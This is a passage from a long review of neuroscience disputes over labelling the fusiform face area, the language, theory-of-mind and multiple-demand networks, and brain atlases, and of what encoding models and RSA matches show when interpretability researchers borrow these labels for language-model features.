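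Kanwisher and Yovel dispute most of this evidence. Greebles look somewhat like faces or bodies, so they are a poor test of the two hypotheses. Gauthier's group also measured a square more than a centimetre wide, which would have included cortex next to the FFA. Three later studies trained people on objects that resemble neither faces nor bodies. None found a significant rise in the FFA, though all three found one in a nearby region that responds to the shapes of objects in general. One later study replicated the result for cars and birds, another found a marginal trend and another found no effect. Even where the effect appeared, the response to faces was at least twice the response to the objects of expertise.

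Both sides have an explanation for one result of the 2000 experiment. People who were better at telling birds or cars apart had a larger FFA response to them, but only when judging where the pictures appeared, not when identifying them. Kanwisher and Yovel think the expertise hypothesis predicts the opposite, and suggest that experts pay more attention to things they care about. Gauthier's group had argued that experts identify birds automatically and novices do so only when the task requires it, so the two groups should differ most when the task doesn't require identification.

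Yovel and Kanwisher also made pairs of houses that differed in their windows and doors, or in the spacing between them, just as pairs of faces differed in their eyes and mouths. They adjusted the pictures until telling two houses apart was as hard as telling two faces apart. The FFA still responded about three times as strongly to the faces. This is good evidence that the region doesn't handle every difficult comparison between similar things. It is weaker evidence against the expertise hypothesis, since the volunteers presumably weren't experts on houses.

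Blind people provide another test. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, taught people who had been blind from early in life to recognize schematic faces converted into sound. Those sounds preferentially activated the left FFA. A lifetime of looking at faces can't explain this, although the volunteers did have some practice with the sounds. The claim that visual practice alone accounts for the FFA now looks weak, but smaller effects of expertise may well be real, and researchers are still testing for them. One article from 2023 has the title *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result of appropriate expertise training or caused by Greebles' face likeness?*

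### Patterns and scales instead of categories

Both of these hypotheses concern what makes the FFA respond strongly. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues argued in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001) that its weak responses matter too. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. They split each person's scans into two halves and measured the pattern of activity across voxels for each category in each half. To tell chairs from shoes, for example, they checked whether the chair pattern from one half correlated better with the other half's chair pattern than with its shoe pattern.

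Across the underside of the temporal lobe, 96% of these comparisons were correct. Accuracy was still 94% after the team removed every voxel that responded most to either of the two categories being compared. With only the voxels that responded most to faces, accuracy was 83%, compared with 50% for guessing, and it was above chance for every category except shoes. Haxby and colleagues concluded that the FFA is not dedicated to faces and is part of a more extended representation of all objects.

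This conclusion depends on the decoder's dictum. Kanwisher and Yovel doubt that the brain uses the FFA's information about objects, since some people who can no longer recognize faces after brain damage still recognize objects. They also doubt that the FFA contains this information. Two other studies found that activity patterns inside face-selective patches did not distinguish one kind of non-face from another. When researchers put electrodes into patches of monkey cortex that fMRI had identified as face-selective, 97% of the cells that responded to pictures responded selectively to faces. If the human FFA is similar, its weak response to a shoe may come from neighbouring cortex that shares a voxel with it.

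In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020), Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues avoided most of this blurring by recording from electrodes in the temporal cortex of eight epilepsy patients. Of 357 recording sites, 48 were selective for human faces. A classifier using all the sites could tell faces from other pictures in all eight patients, but it succeeded in only two when the face-selective sites were removed. Most of the usable information about faces in this group therefore seems to come from a few places, though a few dozen electrodes per person could miss a weak, widespread pattern. The experiment doesn't address the other half of Haxby's claim, that face-selective cortex also carries information about objects.

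Other researchers describe visual cortex using continuous dimensions. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, draw on work by Contier, Baker and Hebart, who started from people's judgements of which objects are alike. A small number of dimensions accounts for these judgements and also predicts activity over large parts of visual cortex. Activity at any one place depends on only some of these dimensions, and the places where it depends on very few coincide with the known category-selective regions. On this account, "face" may describe things at one end of a dimension rather than a separate class. Several studies have found, for example, that visual cortex responds to animacy by degrees, although most people would say that something is either an animal or not.

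The categorical and continuous accounts may be compatible. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* broke down fMRI responses to natural images into dimensions without choosing the categories beforehand. These dimensions formed distinct clusters inside face, body and scene areas, and also extended as maps across visual cortex. They captured differences both within and between categories. A region could therefore prefer faces and still distinguish images along several dimensions.

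### The 720-concept analysis

J. Brendan Ritchie, Susan Wardle, Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam, Dwight Kravitz and Chris Baker tested the categorical view with THINGS, a dataset that includes fMRI responses to pictures of 720 object concepts (kinds of thing). In the face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus in three people, the average response was much higher to nine face concepts than to nine object concepts, as in studies since 1997. But when the researchers plotted the response to each of the 720 concepts in order of strength, the responses formed a skewed distribution with a single peak and no visible boundary between faces and everything else. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included animals and body parts as well as some faces.

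Comparing only two conditions can produce a clean label for a property that varies continuously. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about human height measures nine basketball players and nine jockeys. The two averages would be far apart, and the observer could easily conclude that people come in two sizes. Measuring everyone in a city would show a continuous spread. The name given to the tall group also depends on who was measured. If the observer had measured volleyball players instead of basketball players, height would have looked like a volleyball trait.

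A localizer contrast can mislead in the same way. It produces two averages, which could come from many distributions, including ones with no boundary. Researchers then name the region after whichever of their chosen conditions has the higher average. If they had first compared animals with furniture, they might have found much the same patch of cortex and named it after animals. Ritchie and colleagues write that "one cannot infer selectivity from selective sampling". They add that much of the evidence for separate face and body areas comes from studies that never compared faces directly with bodies, so both areas might really respond selectively to people.

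The analysis does not rule out the defenders' view, however. Nine concepts are about 1% of 720, and a separate group that small would hardly affect the overall shape of the distribution. The mixture at the top of the list is stronger evidence against it, but pictures of animals usually include the animal's face, and Kanwisher and Yovel note that cat faces activate the FFA strongly. The body parts may be there because the scan blurred neighbouring regions together. When Kanwisher's laboratory scanned people with voxels about a ninth of the usual volume, an area that had seemed to respond to both faces and bodies separated into two neighbouring regions, one for each.

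Large samples of pictures can also give a categorical result. Kanwisher and Yovel describe an experiment that tested single cells in monkeys on more than 1,000 natural images. For some cells, the 70 images that produced the strongest responses all contained faces, and every other image produced less than a fifth of the maximum response. The 720-concept analysis therefore shows that the usual contrast would look the same with or without a category boundary in face-selective cortex, but doesn't prove that there is no boundary.

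### Behavioural relevance

Ritchie and colleagues propose that these regions represent the information that matters for a broad kind of behaviour, such as social interaction, navigation or handling objects. In their example, a jogger who wants to get past a woman walking a dog needs to know where she is looking, how fast she is walking and how firmly she is holding the leash. Someone who wants to pet the dog needs some of the same information, but the dog's mood matters much more. Neither has to sort the scene into faces, bodies and tools first. If this is right, the FFA should respond in a graded way to many things that matter socially, and its responses should shift with the viewer's goals.

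The distribution of responses to the 720 concepts fits the idea that responses are graded. There is less evidence about goals, because the volunteers in the THINGS scans did only one task, and the authors acknowledge that the distribution might look different with another. Their best example comes from experiments in which people learned to read alphabets made of pictures of faces or houses. After the training, the pictures produced greater responses in parts of the left hemisphere that already responded to ordinary words. The same face can apparently engage different regions depending on whether the viewer is using it as a letter.

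The more recent label "food" shows how much labelling a region depends on interpretation. Three teams analysed the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI responses to thousands of photographs, and found what looked like an overlooked region for food. They avoided the problem of choosing two conditions by letting the data suggest the groups. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that the food responses lay on both sides of the face region, in cortex that others associate with tools. People pick up both food and tools with their hands, and a later experiment found overlapping responses to the two. "Food", "tools" and "things to grasp" each describe part of this evidence, but they would be very different names for a model feature.

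The behavioural account is attractive, but researchers have tested it less than its rivals. The 720-concept result would also fit an account based on continuous scales unrelated to behaviour. And "relevant to social interaction", like the abstract labels Pessoa discussed, covers so much that it is hard to say what result would count against it.

### Recordings, lesions and stimulation

The best argument for treating the FFA as a real functional unit is that it responds so similarly in different people. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared its responses to 515 natural images in eight volunteers. After correction for measurement noise, the median correlation between people was 0.98. This answers the objection that a localizer collects unrelated voxels that happen to pass the same test. It doesn't favour a categorical account, though, since a region with graded responses could be just as consistent.

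Direct recordings from the brain also support the defenders' case. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports on 44 patients who saw human faces, objects that happen to look like faces, and ordinary objects. Of 773 recording contacts that responded selectively, 591 were selective for human faces only and 162 for both faces and facelike objects. According to *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, exclusive responses to faces become more common towards the front of the temporal lobe, where fMRI signals are poor. fMRI may therefore understate how selective human cortex can be. However, these responses were exclusive only among the pictures tested, and the facelike-object study did not include animals or bodies as separate categories.

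Evidence that face recognition depends on the fusiform face area (FFA) comes partly from prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition after brain damage. Kanwisher and Yovel report that the critical site of damage lies very close to the FFA, and that a few patients cannot recognize faces but can still recognize other objects. A patient known as CK recognized faces normally but had severe trouble recognizing objects. CK had collected toy soldiers and could no longer tell them apart, which is hard to explain if face recognition and expertise with objects rely on the same mechanisms.

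Ritchie and colleagues reply that deficits limited to faces are the exception when researchers test patients systematically on other stimuli, citing among other sources a series of 64 patients with damage to this part of the brain. The rare cases still show that face recognition can be impaired while object recognition is spared, but they don't show that the FFA handles only faces, because accidental damage seldom follows the borders of one region.

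Electrical stimulation is more precise. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures start, and researchers can pass a small current through them. In 24 patients, Allison, Ginter and colleagues found small areas that produced a distinctive electrical response to faces but not to cars or butterflies (*Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*). Stimulating these areas frequently left patients temporarily unable to name familiar faces. Naming also requires memory and speech, so Schrouff and colleagues tested perception more directly. They stimulated sites in the fusiform gyrus while patients looked at a face, and asked whether the face appeared to change.

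| Stimulated site | Face looked distorted | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective (24) | 6 | 18 |
| Not face-selective (28) | 3 | 25 |

Patients reported distortions during real stimulation but not during sham trials without current. One said that facial features had turned into a cartoon. He also reported seeing a face during stimulation with his eyes closed, which is evidence that activity in the area can cause an experience of a face.

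The table gives less support for using the label "face-selective" to predict what a site does. Three-quarters of the face-selective sites had no reported effect. Distortions were reported at the other 25%, compared with 11% of the remaining sites, but if the sites were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six. Schrouff and colleagues believe that current from the three effective non-selective sites spread to neighbouring face-selective ones. Location predicted the effect better, since all nine effective sites were in the rear part of the fusiform gyrus. The researchers call these reports anecdotal because clinical conditions prevented a tightly controlled experiment.

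Sampling is also a problem. The standard procedure had patients look only at a face, so we can't tell whether the same current would have distorted a dog or a hand. An effect also doesn't have to arise at the electrode. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient in whom stimulating each of four face-selective regions reduced face-selectivity in distant ones, some in the other hemisphere. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use face cells as a warning for people who study artificial networks. Lesions and stimulation established that such cells are involved in perceiving faces, but not what they compute or how other regions use the result.

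### What the two sides agree on

Nearly everyone accepts that the FFA is in roughly the same place in most people, and that it responds strongly to human faces and much less to most objects. Both sides also have evidence that responses are graded. At the face-selective sites that Schrouff and colleagues recorded, human faces produced the strongest activity, followed by the faces of other mammals, and then those of birds and marine animals. Ritchie and colleagues say that they do not dispute that the category effects are robust and reliable, and that the older framework has been central to their own research.

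Kanwisher and Yovel attribute much of the FFA's weaker response to non-faces to blurring between neighbouring regions, while Ritchie and colleagues think such responses are signals that need explaining. They also disagree about whether "face" describes the region's function or only the stimulus that most often requires that function. In terms of the four readings of "performs F", there is good evidence that the FFA responds to faces and carries information about them, and fairly good evidence that normal face perception needs at least part of it, but what it computes is still in dispute.

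### What a matched feature would be called

Suppose a team finds that a feature's activity in an image-recognition model closely follows the FFA's over several hundred photographs. The theories imply different names for this feature and different images that should activate it.

| Theory of the FFA | Name for the matched feature | Images that would test the name |
|---|---|---|
| Face specificity | "Faces" | Animals with their faces hidden, which should produce little activity |
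| Expertise | "Fine distinctions within a practised category" | Bird species, in a model trained to tell them apart |
| Distributed patterns | No name of its own, only a part in a wider pattern | Shoes and chairs, whose weak activity should help the model tell them apart |
| Continuous dimensions | A position on scales such as "animal-like" | Things that are intermediate on the scale |
| Behavioural relevance | "Useful for dealing with others" | Hands and postures, with the task varied |

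The match with the FFA isn't evidence for any one of these names over the others, because the region's recorded activity is the same whichever theory is right. Running the test images through the model could rule out some of the names. Until the team does that, "face feature" is justified only as shorthand for a response profile.

Even that shorthand can hide differences between a brain and a model. Dipani and Ratan Murty showed a standard face localizer to 35 trained image models and found face-selective units in all of them. But when they compared responses to individual photographs, the correlation between even the best model's units and the FFA was about 0.32 lower than the correlation between different people's FFAs. The units' responses also differed more between human and animal faces than the FFA's did. Our invented feature avoids this problem because the team chose it for its detailed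 match, but a label based only on a localizer would not.

If the behavioural theory is right, the FFA's function depends on what a person is trying to do with other people and animals. An image classifier that only sorts photographs has no such goals, so its feature could match the FFA's response to every photograph and still not have the FFA's function. A correct account of the FFA would then be a reason not to transfer its label to the feature.

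## Disputed names for the language, theory-of-mind and other brain networks

Researchers who label language model features using the brain as a reference mostly borrow the names of large networks, each a set of areas spread over the cortex. They usually use the language network, the theory-of-mind network and the multiple-demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult tasks. Neuroscientists identify these networks either with functional localizers or from correlated activity. They disagree about the boundaries of some networks, the names of others, and in a few cases a network's function.

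### The case for a language network

Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT has done much of the research supporting the label "language". Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, describe the most common localizer. Volunteers read sentences, such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake", and strings of pronounceable nonwords, such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Both involve seeing letters and sounding them out, so subtracting the response to nonwords from the response to sentences removes most of the response to print and sound. The difference reflects what only the sentences have, including word meanings, grammar and the meaning of the whole sentence. Other contrasts, such as ordinary speech against speech played backwards, pick out the same areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left.

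These areas respond to spoken, written and signed language, and when people produce language. In the experiments that Fedorenko and colleagues review, the areas responded at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else tested, including music, arithmetic and faces. Evidence from brain damage also supports the view that they are specialised for language. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, note that people who have lost nearly all their language can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about causes. But activity in an area during a task does not show that the task depends on it. Judging the meaning of pictures activates the language areas to some degree in healthy people, yet patients with severe aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) do it normally.

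Many linguists expected grammar and meaning to occupy different brain areas, and an influential 2011 experiment by Pallier, Devauchelle and Dehaene seemed to confirm this. Volunteers read twelve-word strings divided into chunks of connected words, ranging from twelve one-word chunks to a single twelve-word phrase. Other volunteers read versions in which nonwords replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which kept the grammar but removed most of the meaning. Activity rose with chunk length in both versions in some areas, suggesting that they handle grammar, and only in the real-word version in others, suggesting that they handle meaning.

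Shain, Kean and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, ran three similar experiments on 75 people. They criticized the original study for giving the two versions to different people, for using the same data to choose the areas and to measure them, and for averaging across brains whose areas don't line up. When they located the network in each person separately, all of it was sensitive to both grammar and meaning, to differing degrees across areas. This fits studies of patients, in which damage to any part of the network causes similar difficulties in understanding grammar, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. If this is right, "syntax" and "semantics" are unsuitable labels for any single part of the network.

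The name "language" is only approximate. The network responds as strongly to a list of unconnected sentences as to a connected passage, so it doesn't seem to build a story or follow a conversation, although most people would count both as using language. Fedorenko and colleagues accept this and call the name a convenient shorthand. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), which Fedorenko co-wrote, argues that understanding also requires a mental model of the situation described. A match with this network would therefore be weak grounds for labelling a model feature "understanding".

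### Objections to the language network

Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, agree with Fedorenko that the rear of the temporal lobe may be the most critical part of the language network. They object that she relies too much on fMRI to decide what is selective for language and treats the network as a single unit. fMRI is slow, so areas that do different things in quick succession could look alike.

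Fedorenko and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Their review describes recordings from electrodes inside the brain, which showed groups of cells responding to different lengths of context, from one word to several. These groups were scattered across the whole network, not separated into their own areas. They conclude that cells can differ in what they compute and still belong to one system, because all of them contribute to processing language. This conclusion supports the network's name, but it also implies that the name doesn't describe the computation in any particular place.

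Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, go further and call the idea of a single language network a misconception. They point out that strokes in the thalamus, deep in the brain, often impair language, particularly word meaning. They also think the contrast between sentences and nonwords is better at finding areas involved in grammar than areas involved in meaning. Using language also takes more than decoding sentences. When someone says "It is cold in here", a listener has to work out that the speaker may want the window closed, which draws on the theory-of-mind network.

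Fedorenko doesn't deny most of this, and her review has a long section on other networks that contribute to language. Forkel and Hagoort include areas that language needs in the language network, while Fedorenko includes only areas that respond to language and to little else. She therefore excludes the theory-of-mind network, which also responds to silent films about what people think.

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, object instead that the localizer is circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then report that it is selective for language. This is only partly fair. The localizer guarantees a stronger response to sentences than to nonwords, but the areas it picks out could still have responded strongly to music or arithmetic. Fedorenko's laboratory also uses separate data to define the areas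 and to measure their responses. As with faces, though, the areas are selective only relative to the tasks researchers have tried.

Drijvers and colleagues also argue that averaging over tens of thousands of voxels exaggerates the selectivity. Fedorenko (2025) replied on social media that each region contains only tens of voxels, and that even voxels tuned to particular meanings respond only when those meanings are expressed in words. Drijvers and colleagues also ask whether the network would still understand text if someone cut it out and kept it alive in a vat. They find this implausible, but Fedorenko need not disagree, given what Casto and colleagues say about understanding.

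Murphy later objects to the account of the function itself. In *Resurrections and Insurrections in the Neurobiology of Language* (2026), he argues that language is one of the systems we think with, and that patients who pass non-verbal tests don't refute this. People who go blind can still hear, but that doesn't mean vision isn't a sense. In one of his examples, a row of balls is white, yellow, green, blue, green, green, orange and green. Asked for "the third green ball", English speakers pick the sixth ball, because the grammar of the phrase makes them count only green ones. Murphy thinks that grammar lets people form thoughts like this more readily, and that tests such as card sorting would not reveal the loss of this advantage. He acknowledges that much of the disagreement depends on how researchers separate "language" from "thought".

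### Where the language network ends

The best evidence that the language network isn't an artefact of the localizer comes from scans analysed without the localizer. Shain and Fedorenko (2026), in *A language network in the individualized functional connectomes of 1,199 human brains*, grouped brain areas by their correlated activity alone. According to Stanford University's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026), they used 1,957 scanning sessions and found a network in each person that responded strongly to language and little else. They found a very similar network after discarding the data from every task that involved language.

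According to the study's published peer review, the network found from non-linguistic tasks resembled the localizer's map less closely than the one found from all the data. The researchers could not tell whether this was because of the tasks or because they had less data. They also confirmed that two existing maps of the language network correlate at only about 0.35 (0.37 on the transformed scale they report), so the maps share about an eighth of their variation. This is partly for a technical reason, since one map gives a probability at every point and the other gives only yes or no. But one also covers more of the left temporal lobe, while the other is more symmetrical and includes an extra frontal area.

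The localizer doesn't determine the network's boundary either. Fedorenko's laboratory once counted an area in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, as part of the network. It meets the localizer's criterion of responding more to sentences than to nonwords. The laboratory later dropped it because it also responds strongly to meaningful pictures, is only loosely connected to the other areas and doesn't react to complex grammar. The Debrief reports that the same laboratory studied 772 people and identified 17 further regions involved in comprehension, which total about 5% of the brain's volume and include parts of the cerebellum and hippocampus.

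"Broca's area" is the most familiar label in this part of the brain, but it is misleading. Neuroscientists usually define the area by its anatomy, and they have drawn its boundaries in different places. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that the area Broca discovered plans speech movements and doesn't respond to meaning, so they leave it out of the language network. The surrounding cortex contains language areas as well as parts of the multiple-demand network, which may help explain why Poldrack found that activity in a 20 mm cube there was only weak evidence of language.

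Studies of brain damage can confuse probabilities in the same way as studies of brain scans. Nina Dronkers found that a group of stroke patients who had trouble articulating words all had damage in one part of the insula, a fold of cortex near Broca's area, and concluded that this part was responsible. But strokes of this kind often damage the insula whether or not they impair speech. Hillis and colleagues compared patients with and without insula damage and found that trouble with articulation was linked to damage in Broca's area but not in the insula.

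### Theory of mind or attention

The usual localizer for theory of mind compares stories about false beliefs with stories about false photographs. In a false-belief story, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, her brother moves them to a shelf without her knowing, and the volunteer says where Anna thinks they are. In the photograph version, someone photographs the keys in the drawer before her brother moves them, and the volunteer says where they are in the photograph. Both tasks require the volunteer to keep track of an outdated record and ignore where the keys really are. The grammar can also match, since Anna can "think that the keys are in the drawer" and a photograph can "show that the keys are in the drawer", so the main difference is that a belief belongs to a mind.

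Areas that respond more to the belief stories include the temporoparietal junction on both sides and parts of the midline cortex. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the right temporoparietal junction is the most selective in adults. It responds to thoughts about mental states in text, pictures and films, but not to faces, voices or descriptions of someone's body or appearance.

Experiments on attention suggest a rival reading. A volunteer watches a screen on which an arrow usually points to where a target will appear. When the target appears on the opposite side, activity rises in or near the same junction. The region may therefore redirect attention, and saying where Anna thinks the keys are may require redirecting it from the shelf to the drawer. A photograph might require less of this, because the question already indicates where to look. The attention account can therefore also predict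 a larger response to beliefs than to photographs, so comparing the two cannot rule it out. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the region does not respond to general mental effort, but this does not rule out the attention account either, because an unexpected target need not be difficult.

Running both tasks on the same people and comparing the locations in each brain would help, because averaging over a group can merge two small areas into one. Scholz and colleagues' evidence for two neighbouring areas comes from roughly this kind of comparison. If they are right, the dispute is about where to draw the boundary between the areas, but if a single area does both jobs, the dispute is about how to describe what it does. Other functions have also been proposed. Forkel and Hagoort describe work by Ma and colleagues in which emotive language activated the right temporoparietal junction, although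 understanding emotive language may well involve thinking about the speaker's mind.

### Why "formal reasoning" is too narrow

The multiple-demand network includes areas of the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides. Researchers find it by comparing brain activity during hard and easy versions of a task. The content of the task hardly matters, since the network responds more to harder versions of spatial and verbal memory tasks, mathematical problems and logic puzzles. Damage to the network reduces people's ability to plan and solve unfamiliar problems.

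Language-model researchers often want a narrower label for the multiple-demand network. Mahowald and colleagues divide the abilities that language use requires, beyond knowledge of the language, into formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of situations and social reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that formal reasoning covers mathematics and logic. Both activate the multiple-demand network, and sums do so whether they are written in digits or in words. But the network is also active when people name a picture on request, check whether a word was in a sentence, listen to distorted speech or follow a foreign language they know badly, so its activity is weak evidence of reasoning.

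"Difficulty" would be a more accurate name for what the multiple-demand network responds to, but it is slightly too broad. A sentence with an awkward structure is hard to read, but it raises activity in the language network and has little effect on the multiple-demand network. The name "multiple demand" has the advantage of describing the network's response without implying a particular account of what it computes.

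### Atlases that name their networks afterwards

Whole-brain atlases often define their networks without using tasks. In 2011, Yeo and colleagues used scans of 1,000 people lying at rest. For each point on the cortex, they measured how strongly its activity correlated with activity at many other points. A clustering algorithm then grouped points with similar correlation profiles into networks. The researchers chose the number of networks, and published one version with 7 and another with 17.

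The algorithm gives the networks numbers, much as an SAE gives a model's features numbers. People add the names later, usually by checking which task experiments activated the same brain areas. This is forward inference again, so a name such as "salience" or "control" has all the weaknesses of a label from a single region, even if the clusters are very reliable. The default mode network is named for being more active at rest than during demanding tasks that direct attention outwards, rather than for a function. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, researchers have linked it to memory, self-directed thought, imagining scenes and processing space, and they still debate its role.

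Different atlases give different names to overlapping territory. Much of what one group calls the multiple-demand network, others call the frontoparietal control network. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* distinguishes networks for theory of mind and for remembering past events, and notes that researchers often refer to them together as the default network. Some researchers think the theory-of-mind and default networks are the same, while Fedorenko and colleagues cite scans of individuals in which they are separate but adjacent. A model feature matched to a single patch of cortex could therefore be labelled "theory of mind" under one atlas and "default" under another.

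Kong and colleagues' toolbox for comparing atlases reveals such conflicts by measuring overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two regions share divided by the sum of their areas. A network entirely inside another three times its size scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. The score helps translate between atlases, but it cannot show which name is correct because it measures only spatial overlap. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, used such a tool to automatically name patterns of model activity after the 17 networks. One pattern in Llama 3 was labelled as "language" and two kinds of "salience" at once, with reduced activity in a visual network.

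Uddin and colleagues wrote their warning about functional names for a working group that neuroscientists set up in 2020 to standardize network names. The group surveyed researchers and found that a few well-known names, such as "default mode network", dominated the answers, but researchers disagreed notably about others. It recommended minimum reporting standards rather than imposing a list of names, partly because networks differ between people and split into smaller ones at finer scales.

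### Which disputes matter most

A dispute over a network's boundaries does the least harm to a borrowed label, because it doesn't affect a feature that matches the undisputed middle of the network. If researchers agree on what activates a network but the name is too narrow, they can choose a better word. A dispute over function is worse, because nobody yet knows which word would be right. The labels rank roughly as follows, from safest to riskiest.

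| Label | Main dispute | Risk in borrowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Boundaries | The feature may match an area at the edge, such as the angular gyrus |
| Formal reasoning | Name | The feature may respond to many kinds of demanding task |
| Theory of mind, for the right temporoparietal junction | Function, or boundaries if there are two areas | The feature may follow shifts of attention |
| Default mode | Function | The name doesn't say what the feature would do |

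"Language" ranks first despite Murphy's objection, because he and Fedorenko agree that the network processes language and disagree about whether that is also a form of thinking. The label for feature 812, which was taken from the right temporoparietal junction, is weaker. The team could strengthen it by giving its volunteers both the belief stories and the arrow task, then matching features only to voxels that respond to beliefs and not to misleading arrows.

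## What a statistical match between a model and a brain region shows

The label transfer argument still needs premise 1, that feature 812 matches the team's patch of the right temporoparietal junction, even if the team chooses the patch well and everyone agrees on what it does. Researchers have compared neural networks with brains for more than a decade, mostly one whole layer at a time. The match scores are often high, but researchers disagree about what produces them.

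### Encoding models and representational similarity

The commonest measure is the brain score of an encoding model. Volunteers and a language model receive the same n sentences. For each sentence the layer gives a row of activations, and these rows form a table X. A voxel gives one response per sentence, and these form a list y. A regression then looks for weights w, one per activation, that bring the weighted sums Xw close to y. A layer often has more activations than there are sentences, so an ordinary regression could reproduce the responses perfectly, noise included. Ridge regression discourages this by penalizing large weights. It chooses the w that minimizes

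‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of squares and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The brain score is the accuracy of the predictions for sentences that the regression has not used. Some researchers report the correlation between predicted and actual responses, and others report

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the predicted response and ȳ is the average response in the training data. An R² of 1 is perfect, and an R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. Scans are so noisy that real values are small. For GPT2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, obtained an R² of 0.03 to 0.04 on scans of people reading short passages. Researchers therefore often divide a model's score by the score they get when they predict one person's brain from other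 people's.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. For every pair of stimuli i and j, researchers calculate how differently the system responds to them:

dᵢⱼ = 1 − correlation(pattern for i, pattern for j)

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers calculate a dissimilarity, d, for each pair of stimuli, once from patterns across a brain region's voxels and once from patterns across a layer's units. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists of d values. With 102 stimuli, each list has 5,151 entries. A high score means that stimuli that produce similar patterns in the brain region also tend to produce similar patterns in the layer.

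Neither measure was designed for a single feature. RSA in this form can't be calculated for one feature, because one feature has no pattern. An encoding model with one predictor fits a straight line, so its score depends only on how well the feature's activity correlates with the region's. A layer's high brain score also reveals little about any single feature, because the regression can combine 1,600 activations in the proportions that best predict the region, even if none of them resembles it individually.

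### Predicting a code without sharing it

A regression can predict one code from another even if the two have different forms. For example, the numbers from 0 to 99 can be written in both decimal and binary. The binary digit worth 64 is 1 for numbers from 64 to 99 and 0 for the rest. A linear regression on the two decimal digits predicts it well, with a correlation of 0.83 between predicted and actual values, because large numbers have a large tens digit. But no binary digit stands for tens. If the binary digits were voxels and the decimal digits were model features, it would be a mistake to conclude from this match that the voxels encode tens.

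The regression can also miss an exact relation. A number's last binary digit is 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even, so the last decimal digit completely determines it. The correlation between the two digits is still only 0.17, because the binary digit alternates between 0 and 1 as the decimal digit rises from 0 to 9.

A match that holds for new stimuli is good evidence that the two systems are systematically related. If someone had assigned the binary codes to the numbers at random, the decimal digits would not help predict the code of a new number. However, such a match is weak evidence that the two systems represent the same things in the same form.

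In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, volunteers looked at photographs, while a language model received only captions, such as "a person walking a dog on the grass under a blue sky". The model's activations matched activity in high-level visual cortex, and matched it better than an average over the separate words of each caption did. The match is possible because the caption and the visual response both depend on what is in the scene.

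### Many models match the same region

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people who had watched 1,102 three-second video clips. The models had learned different tasks, including naming objects, recognizing actions, pairing pictures with captions (the CLIP family), predicting missing parts of videos (V-JEPA 2) and estimating the three-dimensional layout of a scene (VGGT). For each of 19 regions of visual cortex, the researchers used 1,000 clips to choose each model's best layer and the other 102 to score that layer.

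V-JEPA 2 models had the highest scores overall, but versions of CLIP and VGGT came close. To decide which differences were meaningful, the researchers repeatedly drew ten people at random from their ten volunteers, allowing repeats, and recalculated the top model's average score each time. They counted any model whose average fell within the middle 95% of these values as effectively tied with the top model. Most regions had several such ties.

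With encoding models, the best scores also reached or passed the brain-to-brain level in almost every region. In the atlas's fusiform face complex, which overlaps the FFA, a version of CLIP scored 102% of that level and VGGT scored 101%. Labelling layers by these scores would mean calling a layer in each model "faces", although CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions and VGGT was trained to estimate depth and camera position.

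A model can score above 100% without resembling one person's visual cortex more closely than another person's cortex does, because a single person's scan is a noisy predictor and a model's activations contain no scanner noise. The reference level was substantially higher when Höfling and colleagues predicted each person's responses from the average of the other nine.

The result also depends on the measure. In a visual area called LO1, the same version of CLIP scored 133% of the brain-to-brain level with an encoding model and 62% with RSA. The encoding model's freedom to fit weights probably explains much of the difference.

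That freedom can also make the wrong model fit best. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested this using human judgements of which object in a group is the odd one out. The researchers fitted twenty vision models to 4.5 million judgements, generated artificial judgements from one model at a time, and refitted all twenty to those to see whether the model that had produced them also fitted them best. As the subtitle indicates, the best-fitting model isn't always the right one.

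### Comparing a region's relations to other regions

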